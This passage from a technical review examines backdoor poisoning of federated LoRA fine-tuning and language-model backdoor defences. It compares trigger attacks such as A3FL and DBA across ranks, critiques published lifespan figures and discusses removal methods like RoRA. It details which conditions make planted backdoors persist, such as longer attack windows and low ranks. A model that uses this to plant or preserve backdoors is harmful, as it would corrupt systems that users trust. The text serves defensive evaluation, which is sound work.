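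Both measures also depend on a single crossing, and the ASR can jump from one round to the next. A brief peak shortens the convergence time if it comes early in the attack and lengthens the lifespan if it comes late in training. Zhang, Panda and colleagues describe the lifespan as ending in the first round in which the ASR drops below the level, but their formula gives the last round in which it is above. These differ by one round when the ASR declines smoothly, but can be hundreds of rounds apart when it fluctuates.

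The ASR can change sharply over a short period. In one example from *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), it fell from 100% to 0% within two passes over the data and returned to 100% two passes later, though that paper studies a different kind of federation, in which each party holds different attributes of the same records. Zhang, Jia and colleagues average the ASR over the last ten rounds of the attack window because single rounds are unstable. The same averaging would make lifespan measurements more reliable.

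### The set-up

The experiment compares full fine-tuning of ViT-Base on EuroSAT with LoRA fine-tuning at ranks 32, 8 and 2. Each model trains for 1,500 rounds. Unless stated otherwise, five of the 100 clients are malicious and poison a quarter of their images.

Vuillod and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the images for testing and divide the rest among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each client a different mix of classes. Each client receives between 0.5% and 1.5% of the data, or roughly 120 to 365 images, and takes between 16 and 46 gradient steps per round. A malicious client with the largest dataset therefore trains the backdoor for almost three times as many steps as one with the smallest, although the server gives both updates equal weight.

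All four versions use a learning rate of 0.002 and norm clipping with a limit of 1, but they do not train at the same speed. The same limit applies to an update of 85.9 million numbers under full fine-tuning and to one of 81,418 numbers at r = 2. Practitioners often choose a separate learning rate for LoRA. The effect of rank could therefore be larger or smaller at other learning rates and clipping limits.

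### How fast the model learns the backdoor

Vuillod and colleagues ran the baseline attack with the red square without a time limit so they could watch the backdoor develop fully. The ASR passed 95% after 30 rounds at r = 32, while at r = 2 this took 53 rounds. They also give the convergence times for the other three attacks. In the table, the number before the slash is the first round with clean accuracy above 95%, and the number after it is the first round with ASR above 95%.

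| Version | No attack | Baseline | Neurotoxin | DBA | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6 / – | 7 / 29 | 7 / 30 | 6 / 33 | 6 / 26 |
| r = 32 | 6 / – | 6 / 30 | 6 / 31 | 5 / 35 | 6 / 18 |
| r = 8 | 9 / – | 9 / 32 | 10 / 34 | 9 / 31 | 10 / 26 |
| r = 2 | 13 / – | 12 / 53 | 13 / 52 | 13 / 51 | 13 / 28 |

The attacks changed the number of rounds clean accuracy took to converge by at most one, so an operator would not notice them from a delay.

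Nearly all of the slowdown in learning the backdoor occurs between r = 8 and r = 2. With the baseline attack, full fine-tuning needed 29 rounds, r = 32 needed 30 and r = 8 needed 32. There was one malicious update every two rounds on average, so a gap of three rounds corresponds to one or two updates, which random client selection can easily produce. With DBA, r = 8 was the fastest of the four settings. The data thus show that r = 2 slows attacks with a fixed trigger, but not that the slowdown grows steadily with every reduction in rank.

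The protection at r = 2 is also much weaker against A3FL, which adapts its trigger to the model. A3FL needed 28 rounds at this rank, while the other attacks needed 51 to 53. An operator who picks a very small rank to delay a backdoor therefore gains little time against an attacker who can optimise the trigger.

In Vuillod and colleagues' table, the ASR takes from 2.2 times (A3FL at r = 2) to 7 times (DBA at r = 32) as many rounds to converge as clean accuracy. Only 6 of the 16 ratios lie between three and four, although they write that all of them do. They also mention an average factor of 1.5 between the two convergence times, which is lower than any ratio in the table. For an operator who wants to stop training before the model learns the backdoor, the difference in rounds is more useful than the ratio. It was 41 rounds for the baseline at r = 2 but 12 for A3FL at r = 32. Even this difference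 overstates the safe period, because a backdoor can do damage long before its ASR reaches 95%.

### An attack of 30 rounds

With an attack window of 30 rounds, the malicious clients leave while the model is still learning the backdoor. At the end of the window, the baseline attack's ASR was 92% at r = 32, 87% at r = 8 and 83% at r = 2. Once only benign clients remained, the backdoor faded faster at lower ranks. A3FL's 60% lifespan was 400 rounds at r = 32 and 90 at r = 8. If these lifespans are counted from the start of training, the backdoor outlasted the attack by 370 rounds at r = 32 and 60 at r = 8.

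Vuillod and colleagues warn against concluding from this result alone that choosing a small rank makes backdoors fade sooner, because the models did not start the benign-only rounds with equally developed backdoors. With A3FL at r = 32, the ASR passed 95% in round 18, which left 12 rounds of the window, with six expected malicious updates, to strengthen the backdoor. At r = 8, it did not pass 95% until round 26, which left 4 rounds and two expected malicious updates.

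Backdoor lifespan under full fine-tuning differed clearly from the LoRA results and varied a lot between attacks. Full fine-tuning trains the most parameters, so if it had followed the pattern across LoRA ranks, it would have behaved much like r = 32.

### Why a few points of ASR matter so much

Vuillod and colleagues tested whether the seemingly small nine-point gap between 83% and 92% could explain a large difference in lifespan. They kept the model the same and changed only the length of the attack, running the baseline attack on the fully fine-tuned model with windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds. The ASR at the end of the attack was 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%, respectively. The 60% lifespan was more than three times as long after the 100-round attack as after the 40-round attack.

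Rank played no part in this comparison, so the length of the attack alone can produce a threefold difference in lifespan. The longer attack adds 60 rounds to any lifespan counted from round 0, but this does not explain the result, because the ratio is even larger when the attack rounds are subtracted. If the 40-round attack has a lifespan of L, its backdoor lasts for L − 40 benign-only rounds. The 100-round attack has a lifespan of more than 3L, so its backdoor lasts for more than 3L − 100 benign-only rounds, which is more than three times L − 40.

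A likely reason is that the ASR measures how many marked images are classified as the target class, but not by how much the target class wins. After 40 rounds, 6.5% of the marked images were still not classified as the target class, compared with 0.2% after 100 rounds. During the additional rounds, poisoned training can keep raising the target class's score on images already classified that way. This hardly changes the ASR, but it leaves more for later training by honest clients to undo. Vuillod and colleagues do not report these scores, so this explanation is an inference.

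Consistent with this explanation, Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran A3FL with 20 malicious clients, with and without the part that prepares the trigger for future training, and found that the full version's backdoor lasted longer. Both versions had an ASR of 100% when the attack ended. After 500 more rounds, the ASR was 97.7% for the full version and 93.4% for the reduced one, and after 1,000 rounds it was 84.7% and 69.0%. An evaluator can look for such differences before they show up in the ASR by recording the average probability that the model assigns to the target class on marked images, which keeps rising after the ASR has levelled off.

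The 40-round result also shows how uncertain a convergence time can be. Under full fine-tuning, the ASR first passed 95% in round 29 (see the table above), but it was 93.5% after a 40-round attack. Either the ASR fell after first passing 95%, or the two runs developed differently. In both cases, a difference of a few rounds between two convergence times means little.

### An attack of 200 rounds

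Vuillod and colleagues compared the ranks again with a window of 200 rounds, and the order reversed. For the baseline attack, they report 60% lifespans of about 330 rounds for full fine-tuning, 760 for r = 32, 970 for r = 8 and more than 1,500 for r = 2. Their tables give 767 for r = 32 and 960 for r = 8, which the calculations below use.

This time, all four versions had long passed an ASR of 95% when the malicious clients left. The r = 32 version had reached that level 170 rounds earlier and the r = 2 version 147 rounds earlier. The smallest adapter thus had slightly less time to strengthen its backdoor, yet the backdoor lasted longest there, so the advantage must come from slower forgetting rather than better injection. Vuillod and colleagues link the slower forgetting to smaller parameter changes from round to round. Full fine-tuning now also fit the pattern, with a backdoor lifespan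 closest to that of r = 32.

Even a 200-round window may be too short for some attacks. Vuillod and colleagues see signs between rounds 200 and 700 that the window ended too early for DBA, which splits its trigger, even though DBA had passed an ASR of 95% within 51 rounds at every rank. Reaching 95% therefore does not prove that the backdoor is fully planted.

Comparing ranks is fairer if each attack ends at the same stage of injection rather than in the same round. For example, the evaluator could remove the malicious clients once they have sent 50 updates after the ASR first passed 95%. Only this matched comparison isolates the effect of rank on forgetting, but a fixed attack window is still useful for measuring what happens if the operator finds the malicious clients after a given time.

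### Subtracting the attack, and the problem with CIFAR-10

Vuillod and colleagues also ran the 200-round attack on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. The table lists the 60% lifespans they report for the baseline attack. The numbers in parentheses are those lifespans minus 200, assuming the reported values are indices of training rounds.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | r = 32 | r = 8 | r = 2 |
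|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 330 (130) | 767 (567) | 960 (760) | >1,500 (>1,300) |
| GTSRB | 365 (165) | 699 (499) | 887 (687) | 986 (786) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 (−110) | 200 (0) | 203 (3) | 230 (30) |

For EuroSAT the assumption is almost certainly right. Training lasted 1,500 rounds and only 1,300 of them came after the attack, so a lifespan of more than 1,500 makes sense only as the number of a training round, not as a count of rounds since the attack. The entry also means that the ASR was still above 60% when training stopped, so it is unknown how much longer the backdoor would have lasted. Averages or ratios that treat the entry as 1,500 understate the backdoor's lifespan.

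The subtraction makes the differences between the versions larger. On EuroSAT, the reported lifespan at r = 32 is 2.3 times that of full fine-tuning, but the backdoor survived 4.4 times as many benign-only rounds at r = 32 and at least ten times as many at r = 2.

The order is the same on GTSRB, but the lowest rank has a smaller effect. Going from r = 8 to r = 2 added 99 rounds, compared with at least 540 on EuroSAT. Switching from full fine-tuning to r = 32 made the largest difference on GTSRB, at 334 rounds. On a task like this one, the choice to use LoRA would affect a backdoor's persistence more than the choice among the three ranks.

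The CIFAR-10 lifespans do not make sense if they are read as the numbers of training rounds. Under full fine-tuning, the ASR passed 95% in round 30. A lifespan of 90 would mean that it fell below 60% after round 90 and stayed there, even though the attack continued for another 110 rounds with about 55 more malicious updates. At r = 32 the ASR would have fallen below 60% as soon as the attack ended, and at r = 8 three rounds later. Slow injection cannot explain these lifespans, because the convergence times on CIFAR-10 (30, 28, 30 and 51 rounds) are almost the same as on EuroSAT.

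There are several possible explanations:

- The CIFAR-10 row may count from the end of the attack, as other papers do. The backdoor would then have survived 90, 200, 203 and 230 benign-only rounds, which is plausible. But the table would be mixing two ways of counting, since the EuroSAT row cannot use this one.
- The program may return the first round in which the ASR drops below 60%, as in the verbal definition by Zhang, Panda and colleagues. A short dip in round 90 would then end the lifespan even if the ASR recovered immediately.
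- The CIFAR-10 runs may have used a shorter attack window than the 200 rounds given in the table's caption.
- The 90 may be a misprint. This would account for the impossible value but not for the very short lifespans next to it.

Vuillod and colleagues do not state the round from which they count lifespans, and their only comment on the CIFAR-10 values is that the results are the same as on EuroSAT. They have published their code and additional graphs in a repository, where readers who want to use the CIFAR-10 numbers can look for the function that computes the lifespan and for the ASR between rounds 90 and 200.

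The differences between settings are the same whichever round the count starts from, as long as the whole row uses the same one. The difference between r = 32 and r = 2 is 30 rounds, so rank had very little effect on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning is 110 rounds below r = 32. It is still unclear how long the backdoor outlasts the attack, and the two main interpretations lead to very different advice. Under one, the ASR falls below 60% within a few dozen honest rounds at any of the three ranks, while under the other it takes more than 200 honest rounds to fall that far at the two lowest ranks.

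Even when rounds are counted consistently, the amount of training per round differs between tasks. If the CIFAR-10 clients share its standard 50,000 training images, an average client holds 500 and takes about 62 gradient steps per round, twice as many as on EuroSAT. Honest clients then have twice as many steps in each round to overwrite the backdoor. Evaluators comparing tasks should report the number of gradient steps honest clients take along with the number of rounds.

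### Fewer attackers, more attackers and more poisoned data

Vuillod and colleagues also repeated the 200-round baseline attack on EuroSAT with other attacker budgets. The table gives each 60% lifespan as a round index, so subtracting 200 gives the number of benign-only rounds.

| Malicious clients | Poisoned share of their data | Full fine-tuning | r = 32 | r = 8 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
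| 2 | 25% | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| 5 | 25% | 330 | 767 | 960 | >1,500 |
| 5 | 50% | 367 | 756 | 886 | 1,166 |
| 5 | 100% | 374 | 751 | 909 | >1,500 |
| 10 | 25% | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |

With two malicious clients, the backdoor's lifespan differs by at most 12 rounds across the three ranks, apparently because slower forgetting at r = 2 just made up for the weaker injection. At r = 2, the ASR passed 95% only in round 186, which left 14 rounds of the window, enough for about three more malicious updates. At r = 8 there was time for about 12 more after the ASR passed 95%, and at r = 32 for about 22.

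A 200-round attack window therefore did not guarantee that the model fully learned the backdoor. Whether a window is long enough depends on the LoRA rank and on how many malicious updates arrive during it. A small federation with one or two malicious clients may need several hundred rounds of attack before the effect of rank on forgetting becomes visible.

This row also gives a rough estimate of where the order of the ranks reverses. The three ranks were about equal after an expected 40 malicious updates, which five malicious clients would deliver in 80 rounds. If we instead assume that the ranks are equal once r = 2 has received three updates after reaching 95%, five malicious clients would reach that point around round 59. Both estimates lie between the 30-round attack, where low ranks lost the backdoor sooner, and the 200-round attack, where they lost it later. Because both rest on a single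 row, 60 to 80 rounds is a range to test by simulating the system with the expected number of malicious clients.

With full fine-tuning, the budget hardly affected how long the backdoor lasted. Its lifespan was 330 to 374 rounds across all five settings, of which 130 to 174 were benign-only, and it was longer with two malicious clients than with five. Once the attack has succeeded, the backdoor in the fully fine-tuned model seems to fade at about the same speed whatever the budget.

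The results for r = 2 are harder to believe. With five malicious clients, the backdoor lasted beyond round 1,500 when they poisoned 25% of their data, ended in round 1,166 at 50%, and lasted beyond round 1,500 again at 100%. Increasing the number of malicious clients from five to ten also cut the lifespan, to 1,254 rounds. A stronger attacker may sometimes do worse, but there is no obvious reason why the lifespan should fall when the poisoned share doubles and rise when it doubles again, so variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

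Such variation should be largest where the ASR falls most slowly. For illustration, a straight-line decline from 95% to 60% might take 130 rounds under full fine-tuning. The ASR would then lose about 27 points per 100 rounds, so a chance difference of 10 points between two runs would shift the lifespan by about 37 rounds. If the decline took 1,000 rounds, the ASR would lose 3.5 points per 100 rounds, and the same difference would shift the lifespan by almost 290 rounds. The gaps in the r = 2 column are at least 246 and 334 rounds, so a moderate difference in ASR would be enough to cause them.

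### How much the order of the ranks depends on chance

Vuillod and colleagues report one value for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars. The same EuroSAT values for the standard budget appear in several of their tables, probably from one set of runs, so they are not independent confirmation. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* notes that an attack can succeed with one random seed and collapse with another, and recommends that evaluators test several.

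There are no repeat runs, but the different attacker budgets can serve as a rough substitute. Excluding the row with two malicious clients, where the injection was barely complete at r = 2, each version has four settings. The backdoor lasted 330 to 374 rounds with full fine-tuning, 751 to 812 at r = 32, 886 to 982 at r = 8, and 1,166 to more than 1,500 at r = 2, so the ranges do not overlap. The gap between r = 32 and r = 8 is also fairly stable across settings, at 130 to 193 rounds.

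The three ranks fall in the same order in all seven published settings with a 200-round window (five budgets on EuroSAT and single runs on GTSRB and CIFAR-10). Three ranks can appear in six orders, so if rank had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of getting this particular order all seven times would be about 1 in 280,000. The runs may well share a data split or a sequence of selected clients, which would make the agreement weaker evidence, and two of the seven settings separate some ranks by only two or three rounds. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the order. Vuillod and colleagues report the same effect of rank on a second architecture, the Swin Transformer.

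The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. On EuroSAT, the backdoor lasted from 12 to more than 749 rounds longer at r = 2 than at r = 32, depending on the budget. An operator can't use these tables to choose a safe waiting time, especially at r = 2, where the backdoor outlasted two of the five runs.

Before relying on such a number, an evaluator should check the repository for repeated runs or carry out new ones. Repeats at r = 2 with five malicious clients would be the most useful, because they would show whether the dip at a poisoned share of 50% is real. Each repeat should use a new sequence of selected clients, the same for all ranks. The runs at r = 2 should also continue well past round 1,500, until the ASR has stayed below the chosen level long enough to rule out a temporary drop.

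## Why a lower rank slows both the learning and the forgetting of a backdoor

The simplest explanation for the effect of rank is that a small adapter changes slowly whether attackers or benign clients train it, so it learns and forgets a backdoor slowly. This fits the results at r = 2. It fits r = 32 less well, because at that rank the vision transformer learned the red-square backdoor about as fast as under full fine-tuning but kept it for more than four times as many benign-only rounds. Existing theory helps explain parts of this, but most of it comes from centrally trained language models, and each piece covers only learning or only forgetting.

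### The ordinary task first, the backdoor later

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages in how a pretrained model learns from a partly poisoned dataset. In the "moderate-fitting" stage, the model learns the patterns of the ordinary task, which most samples share. It learns rare patterns, including the trigger, only in the later "overfitting" stage. The main experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify texts, with nonsense words or an unusual sentence structure as triggers.

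The same order appears without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, with 464 news items from a different classification task. When they restricted the model's capacity as far as their method allowed, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news items. A backdoor is also a rare second task, so anything that keeps training in the early stage should hinder it. In most of Zhu and colleagues' tests, fewer passes over the data, a lower learning rate and a smaller capacity each reduced the ASR.

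LoRA also reduces capacity, but ordinary LoRA did not defend well against backdoors. Zhu and colleagues argue that LoRA limits the rank of each matrix separately, while the total over all layers remains large. In the ViT experiments, for example, 24 adapted matrices at r = 2 together allow 48 independent directions of change under the standard initialisation, and the clients also train the whole head. That may be plenty for a rule as simple as "red square means class 2".

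Zhu and colleagues generated all the model's trainable weights from one small network with a narrow bottleneck. In one test on SST-2 with nonsense words as the trigger, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The method was less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence, with the attack still succeeding 42.2% of the time at a bottleneck of one number.

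This bottleneck probably does not limit capacity. The last layer of the generating network has at least one trainable weight for every number it produces, so it can produce any set of weights even when the bottleneck is a single number. A narrower bottleneck does tend to make each training step change the generated weights less, much as a lower learning rate would. This follows from the published formula, not from a measurement, but it shows how easily an experiment meant to test capacity can end up testing training speed. The ViT experiments have the same problem.

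Vuillod and colleagues recognise the two stages in their own runs, where the ASR stayed flat for about 15 rounds while the model learned to classify satellite images. They suggest that Zhu and colleagues could not observe the transition in detail with ordinary LoRA because the model learned the backdoor too quickly.

However, the delay could also come from federated training, in which malicious updates arrive irregularly and averaging dilutes them. The malicious client's local model may learn the square within one round of local training, while the global model needs many such updates before the effect shows. An evaluator can check this by measuring the local model's ASR just before the client sends its update. If that ASR is high in round 5 while the global one is near zero, dilution explains more of the delay than any tendency of the model to learn the ordinary task first.

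Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite order in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They fine-tuned BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on SST-2 with words or a sentence as triggers, and the backdoor converged faster than the ordinary task. They attribute this to the simplicity of the backdoor rule. The trigger produces the same output whatever the rest of the text contains, and neural networks tend to fit such slowly varying functions before more intricate ones. They also warn that reducing capacity works only with settings tuned carefully to each attack. Their own defence combines LoRA with a rescaling that makes the ordinary task easier to learn, and corrects the gradients using a few dozen samples known to be clean.

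The closest evidence for images comes from a smaller test in which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. At a low learning rate, the network mostly learned the ordinary task during the first few passes over the data. An earlier study found that poisoned samples were learned first, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it did not use ImageNet pretraining or a low learning rate. When they blended the trigger into the whole image, neither a lower learning rate nor fewer passes helped. The order seen on the vision transformer is therefore plausible for a pretrained model and a small patch, but it may not hold for other triggers or learning rates.

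### How rank limits what a training step can change

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, try to derive the effect of LoRA from the structure of the model, independently of the dataset and the attack. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of the gradients of the model's output F with respect to the trained parameters θ:

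K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant throughout training. Liang and colleagues use this idealisation to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning only at the start of training.

Take one layer that receives the vectors y and y′ for the two inputs. The layer's own weights contribute y · y′ to the kernel under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, in the notation used here, they contribute

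(yA) · (y′A)

so training can use only what is left of the inputs after A has compressed them to r numbers. If A starts with random entries of variance v and the layer has n inputs, the matrix AAᵀ has r eigenvalues close to nv, and the others are zero. Standard LoRA software sets v to 1/(3n). For a matrix with 768 inputs at r = 2, this leaves two directions at a third of their full strength and 766 at zero, whereas full fine-tuning has all 768 at full strength.

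Liang and colleagues use the kernel to calculate the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters. They summarize its eigenvalues in two measures of complexity and prove that neither is larger for LoRA than for full fine-tuning if r ≤ n and v ≤ 1/n. Ordinary settings meet both conditions.

A backdoor attacker wants the model to treat an ordinary image and its marked copy differently. This is easiest when the gradients of the two images are nearly perpendicular, because the model can then learn the backdoor without disturbing the ordinary task. A low rank leaves fewer directions in which to separate the gradients, so it should make the backdoor harder to learn. LoRA should be more vulnerable, however, to untargeted poisoning, where the attacker gives samples wrong labels and wants the false gradients to interfere with the true ones as much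 as possible.

The proof covers the two measures of complexity. That lower complexity means fewer backdoors is an interpretation, though the experiments support it. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six text classification tasks, five times per setting, and added a fixed string of punctuation marks to the poisoned samples. With LoRA at r = 8, the model resisted the backdoor better than under full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some datasets, but on CoLA the two were about equal. Across ranks from 4 to 512, resistance fell as the rank rose. A smaller initial variance of A also increased resistance.

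The experiments used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low-rank LoRA and a tenth of that for high ranks and full fine-tuning. The higher rate should have helped the low-rank models learn the backdoor, so it does not explain why they resisted it better. But because the learning rate changed along with rank, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

Liang and colleagues recommend setting the rank as low as performance permits when backdoors are the concern. But in their experiments, randomly flipped labels did more harm at low ranks. On SST-2, performance under that attack dropped markedly once the rank fell below about 16.

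The advice does not address how long a backdoor lasts in a federated system that keeps training after an attack. In these experiments, the poisoned samples remain in the dataset until training ends, and evaluation follows immediately. The results cover only injection because the backdoor has no period of honest training in which to fade. The theory suggests that a lower rank will make the backdoor last longer, since a smaller kernel also weakens the effect of honest samples.

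The same limit can be written down for one training step with PiSSA. Let G be the gradient for the full weight matrix W and η the learning rate. Full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. A client with an adapter changes A by −ηGBᵀ and B by −ηAᵀG instead, so for a small step of plain gradient descent, the product AB changes by approximately

−η (GBᵀB + AAᵀG)

Under the standard initialisation, B starts at zero, so GBᵀB is zero at first and only the AAᵀ part of the kernel remains. Under PiSSA, both parts are present from the start. AAᵀ keeps only the r strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix and multiplies each by its singular value, and BᵀB does the same on the other side. A single step therefore uses far fewer directions at r = 2 than at r = 32.

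The formula applies equally to malicious and honest gradients, so a lower rank that slows a malicious client in planting the backdoor also slows the honest clients who would later overwrite it.

Some of the analysis by Liang and colleagues does not apply to PiSSA. Its singular values may be greater than 1, and the proof that LoRA's kernel is always the smaller one fails if they are. The recommendation to reduce the random initial variance does not apply either, because PiSSA has none. Since Vuillod and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the standard initialisation, the effect of rank probably does not depend on the choice of initialisation.

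### What happens inside the model after the attack

To see why the backdoor lasted so long at r = 2, Vuillod and colleagues recorded the features (the vector that the model passes to its classification head) for ordinary and marked images. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together.

When the 200-round baseline attack ended, the plots for r = 2 and full fine-tuning looked similar, with marked images from all classes mostly forming one group near the target class. After a thousand honest rounds, this group was still there at r = 2. Under full fine-tuning it had broken up, and marked images again lay with their true classes. The arrangement of the ordinary images had also changed considerably under full fine-tuning, but little at r = 2.

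The plots also help to locate the backdoor. The features come from below the head, where the adapters are the only trained parts at r = 2, so the adapters must cause the marked images to cluster. The head may strengthen the backdoor, but it does not have to detect the square.

Distances in a t-SNE plot have no fixed scale, and these plots cover only two rounds of one attack. A more reliable measurement would use all 768 feature values to track each marked image's distance from the centres of its true class and the target class through every stage of training.

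Vuillod and colleagues also measured how far the model drifts. Every 50 rounds, they took the difference between the current parameters and those of 50 rounds earlier, and calculated the standard deviation of its entries:

σ = std(θₜ − θₜ₋₅₀)

After round 500, σ averaged about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ at r = 2, roughly 50 times smaller than under full fine-tuning. At r = 32, it was about 10 times smaller than under full fine-tuning. ASR declined faster when σ was larger, which Vuillod and colleagues take as support for the idea that LoRA slows training and so delays the overwriting of the backdoor.

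The strength of this support depends on which parameters the standard deviation covers, which they do not state. If it covers only the trained parameters, a typical one moved 50 times less at r = 2. If it covers the whole model, the frozen weights add millions of zeros to the calculation, which lower σ even when the trained parameters move as much as before.

When only a share p of the entries changes, and the changes average to about zero, σ is multiplied by √p. At r = 2, clients train 81,418 of roughly 85.9 million parameters, so σ would be about 32 times smaller even if each trained parameter moved exactly as far as under full fine-tuning. At r = 32, it would be about 8.5 times smaller. These factors are close to the reported 50 and 10. This would mean that a typical trained parameter moved only about 1.5 times less at r = 2 than under full fine-tuning, and 1.2 times less at r = 32.

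The backdoor is stored in the trained parameters, so a difference of 1.5 would only weakly explain why it lasts at least ten times as long. The published code should show which reading is right.

Even a standard deviation over the trained parameters alone would compare quantities that aren't equivalent. An entry of A is multiplied by entries of B before it affects the model, so changing it can have a larger or smaller effect than an equal change to an entry of W. A fair comparison would compute the product AB and compare the change in each complete query and value matrix. It would be better still to measure how much 50 honest rounds change the model's scores on marked images, because those scores determine whether the backdoor still works.

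### A threshold for outweighing a backdoor

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studies forgetting directly, but in a language model that someone poisoned before publishing it and a user then fine-tuned on clean data with LoRA. The backdoor often survives. Luong and Chen argue that this happens because LoRA's updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, whereas other researchers have blamed the low rank.

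They analyse a single linear classifier with poisoned, frozen weights W_pre. LoRA adds a change ΔW, multiplied by a scale s. For an image or text with the trigger, let M be the score of the correct class minus the score of the attacker's class. The backdoor fails on that input, in the sense that the correct class beats the attacker's, when M is positive. M has one part from the frozen weights and one from LoRA:

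M(s) = M_pre + s · M_Δ

Luong and Chen bound each part using the largest singular value of the matrix it comes from, σ_pre for the frozen weights and σ_Δ for the LoRA change. This value is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Leaving out a constant that both parts share, the bounds are

M_pre ≥ −ρ_bd · σ_pre and M_Δ ≥ ρ_eff · σ_Δ

Here ρ_bd, a number between 0 and 1, describes how fully the backdoor exploits the strength of the frozen weights. The other coefficient, ρ_eff, is the difference between two quantities: how well the LoRA change supports the correct class on ordinary inputs, and how much the trigger can disturb that support. If ρ_eff is positive, adding the bounds shows that M(s) is certain to be positive once s exceeds

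s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

In an invented example, ρ_bd = 0.2, ρ_eff = 0.4, σ_pre = 20 and σ_Δ = 1. The frozen weights then favour the attacker's class by at most 0.2 × 20 = 4, and each unit of s adds at least 0.4 in favour of the correct class, so the threshold is s* = 4 / 0.4 = 10. If LoRA training had produced a change twice as strong, the threshold would be 5. If the trigger disturbed the change so much that ρ_eff fell to 0.1, the threshold would be 40.

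The published proof has a small error: its assumption about the frozen weights makes ρ_bd a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, but the argument requires an upper bound. The result holds if ρ_bd is the backdoor's maximum strength. Even then, s* is a scale at which the backdoor is guaranteed to fail, and a particular backdoor may fail at a smaller one. With more than two classes, the model could still choose a class that is neither the correct one nor the backdoor's target.

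In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen examined, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer, which makes the threshold hard to reach. When they increased s on a fine-tuned LLaMA model, the ASR at first stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, as the theory suggests. But at s = 128, clean accuracy also fell.

Their remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly switches off a tenth of the pretrained contribution so the adapter must learn more of the ordinary task. It also penalises changes that point in the same directions as the pretrained weights. After training, it enlarges the adapters in the top three layers until their largest singular values match those of the frozen matrices. The table gives the ASR on SST-2 after fine-tuning on clean data. The triggers are the rare word "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie".

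| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | PiSSA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 42.6% | 7.5% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 84.8% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.3% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |

Clean accuracy with RoRA stayed within about two points of ordinary LoRA's in these six cases. The comparison somewhat favors RoRA, since Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for it and copied the results for full fine-tuning and LoRA from an earlier paper. RoRA was less reliable on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the ASR remained at 75% in one setting.

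The first two columns agree with the ViT results in that full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA in every row. But full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. On CoLA, it left an ASR of at least 98% with all three models and both triggers. Luong and Chen also cite 2025 work by Shuttleworth and colleagues suggesting that LoRA can forget pretrained knowledge too, under some conditions, when a model learns several tasks in turn.

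Their case against low rank as the main cause is incomplete. They vary the rank for RoRA and find that it works well at most ranks, which shows that a low-rank adapter can suppress a backdoor. But they report no such comparison for ordinary LoRA, so we don't know whether it would have forgotten more at a higher rank.

### Why the threshold does not carry over to federated training

Luong and Chen study a backdoor in frozen weights, which fine-tuning can outweigh but not change. In the ViT experiments, the backdoor is in the adapters and the head, where honest clients can overwrite it directly. The ratio σ_pre/σ_Δ is therefore a poor predictor of how long a federated backdoor will last, because σ_pre does not describe the matrix that contains the backdoor.

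RoRA's enlargement step could even do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on a marked image the frozen weights add 1 to the correct class's score and the poisoned adapter adds 3 to the score of the attacker's class. At s = 1, the attacker's class leads by 2. Doubling the scale increases that lead to 5, while reducing the scale to a quarter puts the correct class ahead by 0.25. A real transformer is not linear, and a weaker adapter would also lose some of what it learned from honest clients. Still, the example shows that enlarging an adapter helps only if the backdoor is outside the adapter.

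RoRA's penalty also conflicts with PiSSA, which starts training in the directions that the penalty discourages. Luong and Chen tried combining the two, with mixed results. With the sentence trigger, the combination reduced the ASR from 97.3% to 32.3% for RoBERTa on SST-2, but only from 98.8% to 94.4% for LLaMA on CR, a set of customer reviews.

The general idea behind the threshold is still useful. A backdoor disappears when honest training has changed the scores on marked images by more than the target class's lead. A longer attack increases that lead, and the backdoor lasts longer if a low rank reduces the change per honest round. It remains unclear whether rank itself or something else in the ViT experiments reduces that change.

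### Rival explanations for the effect of rank

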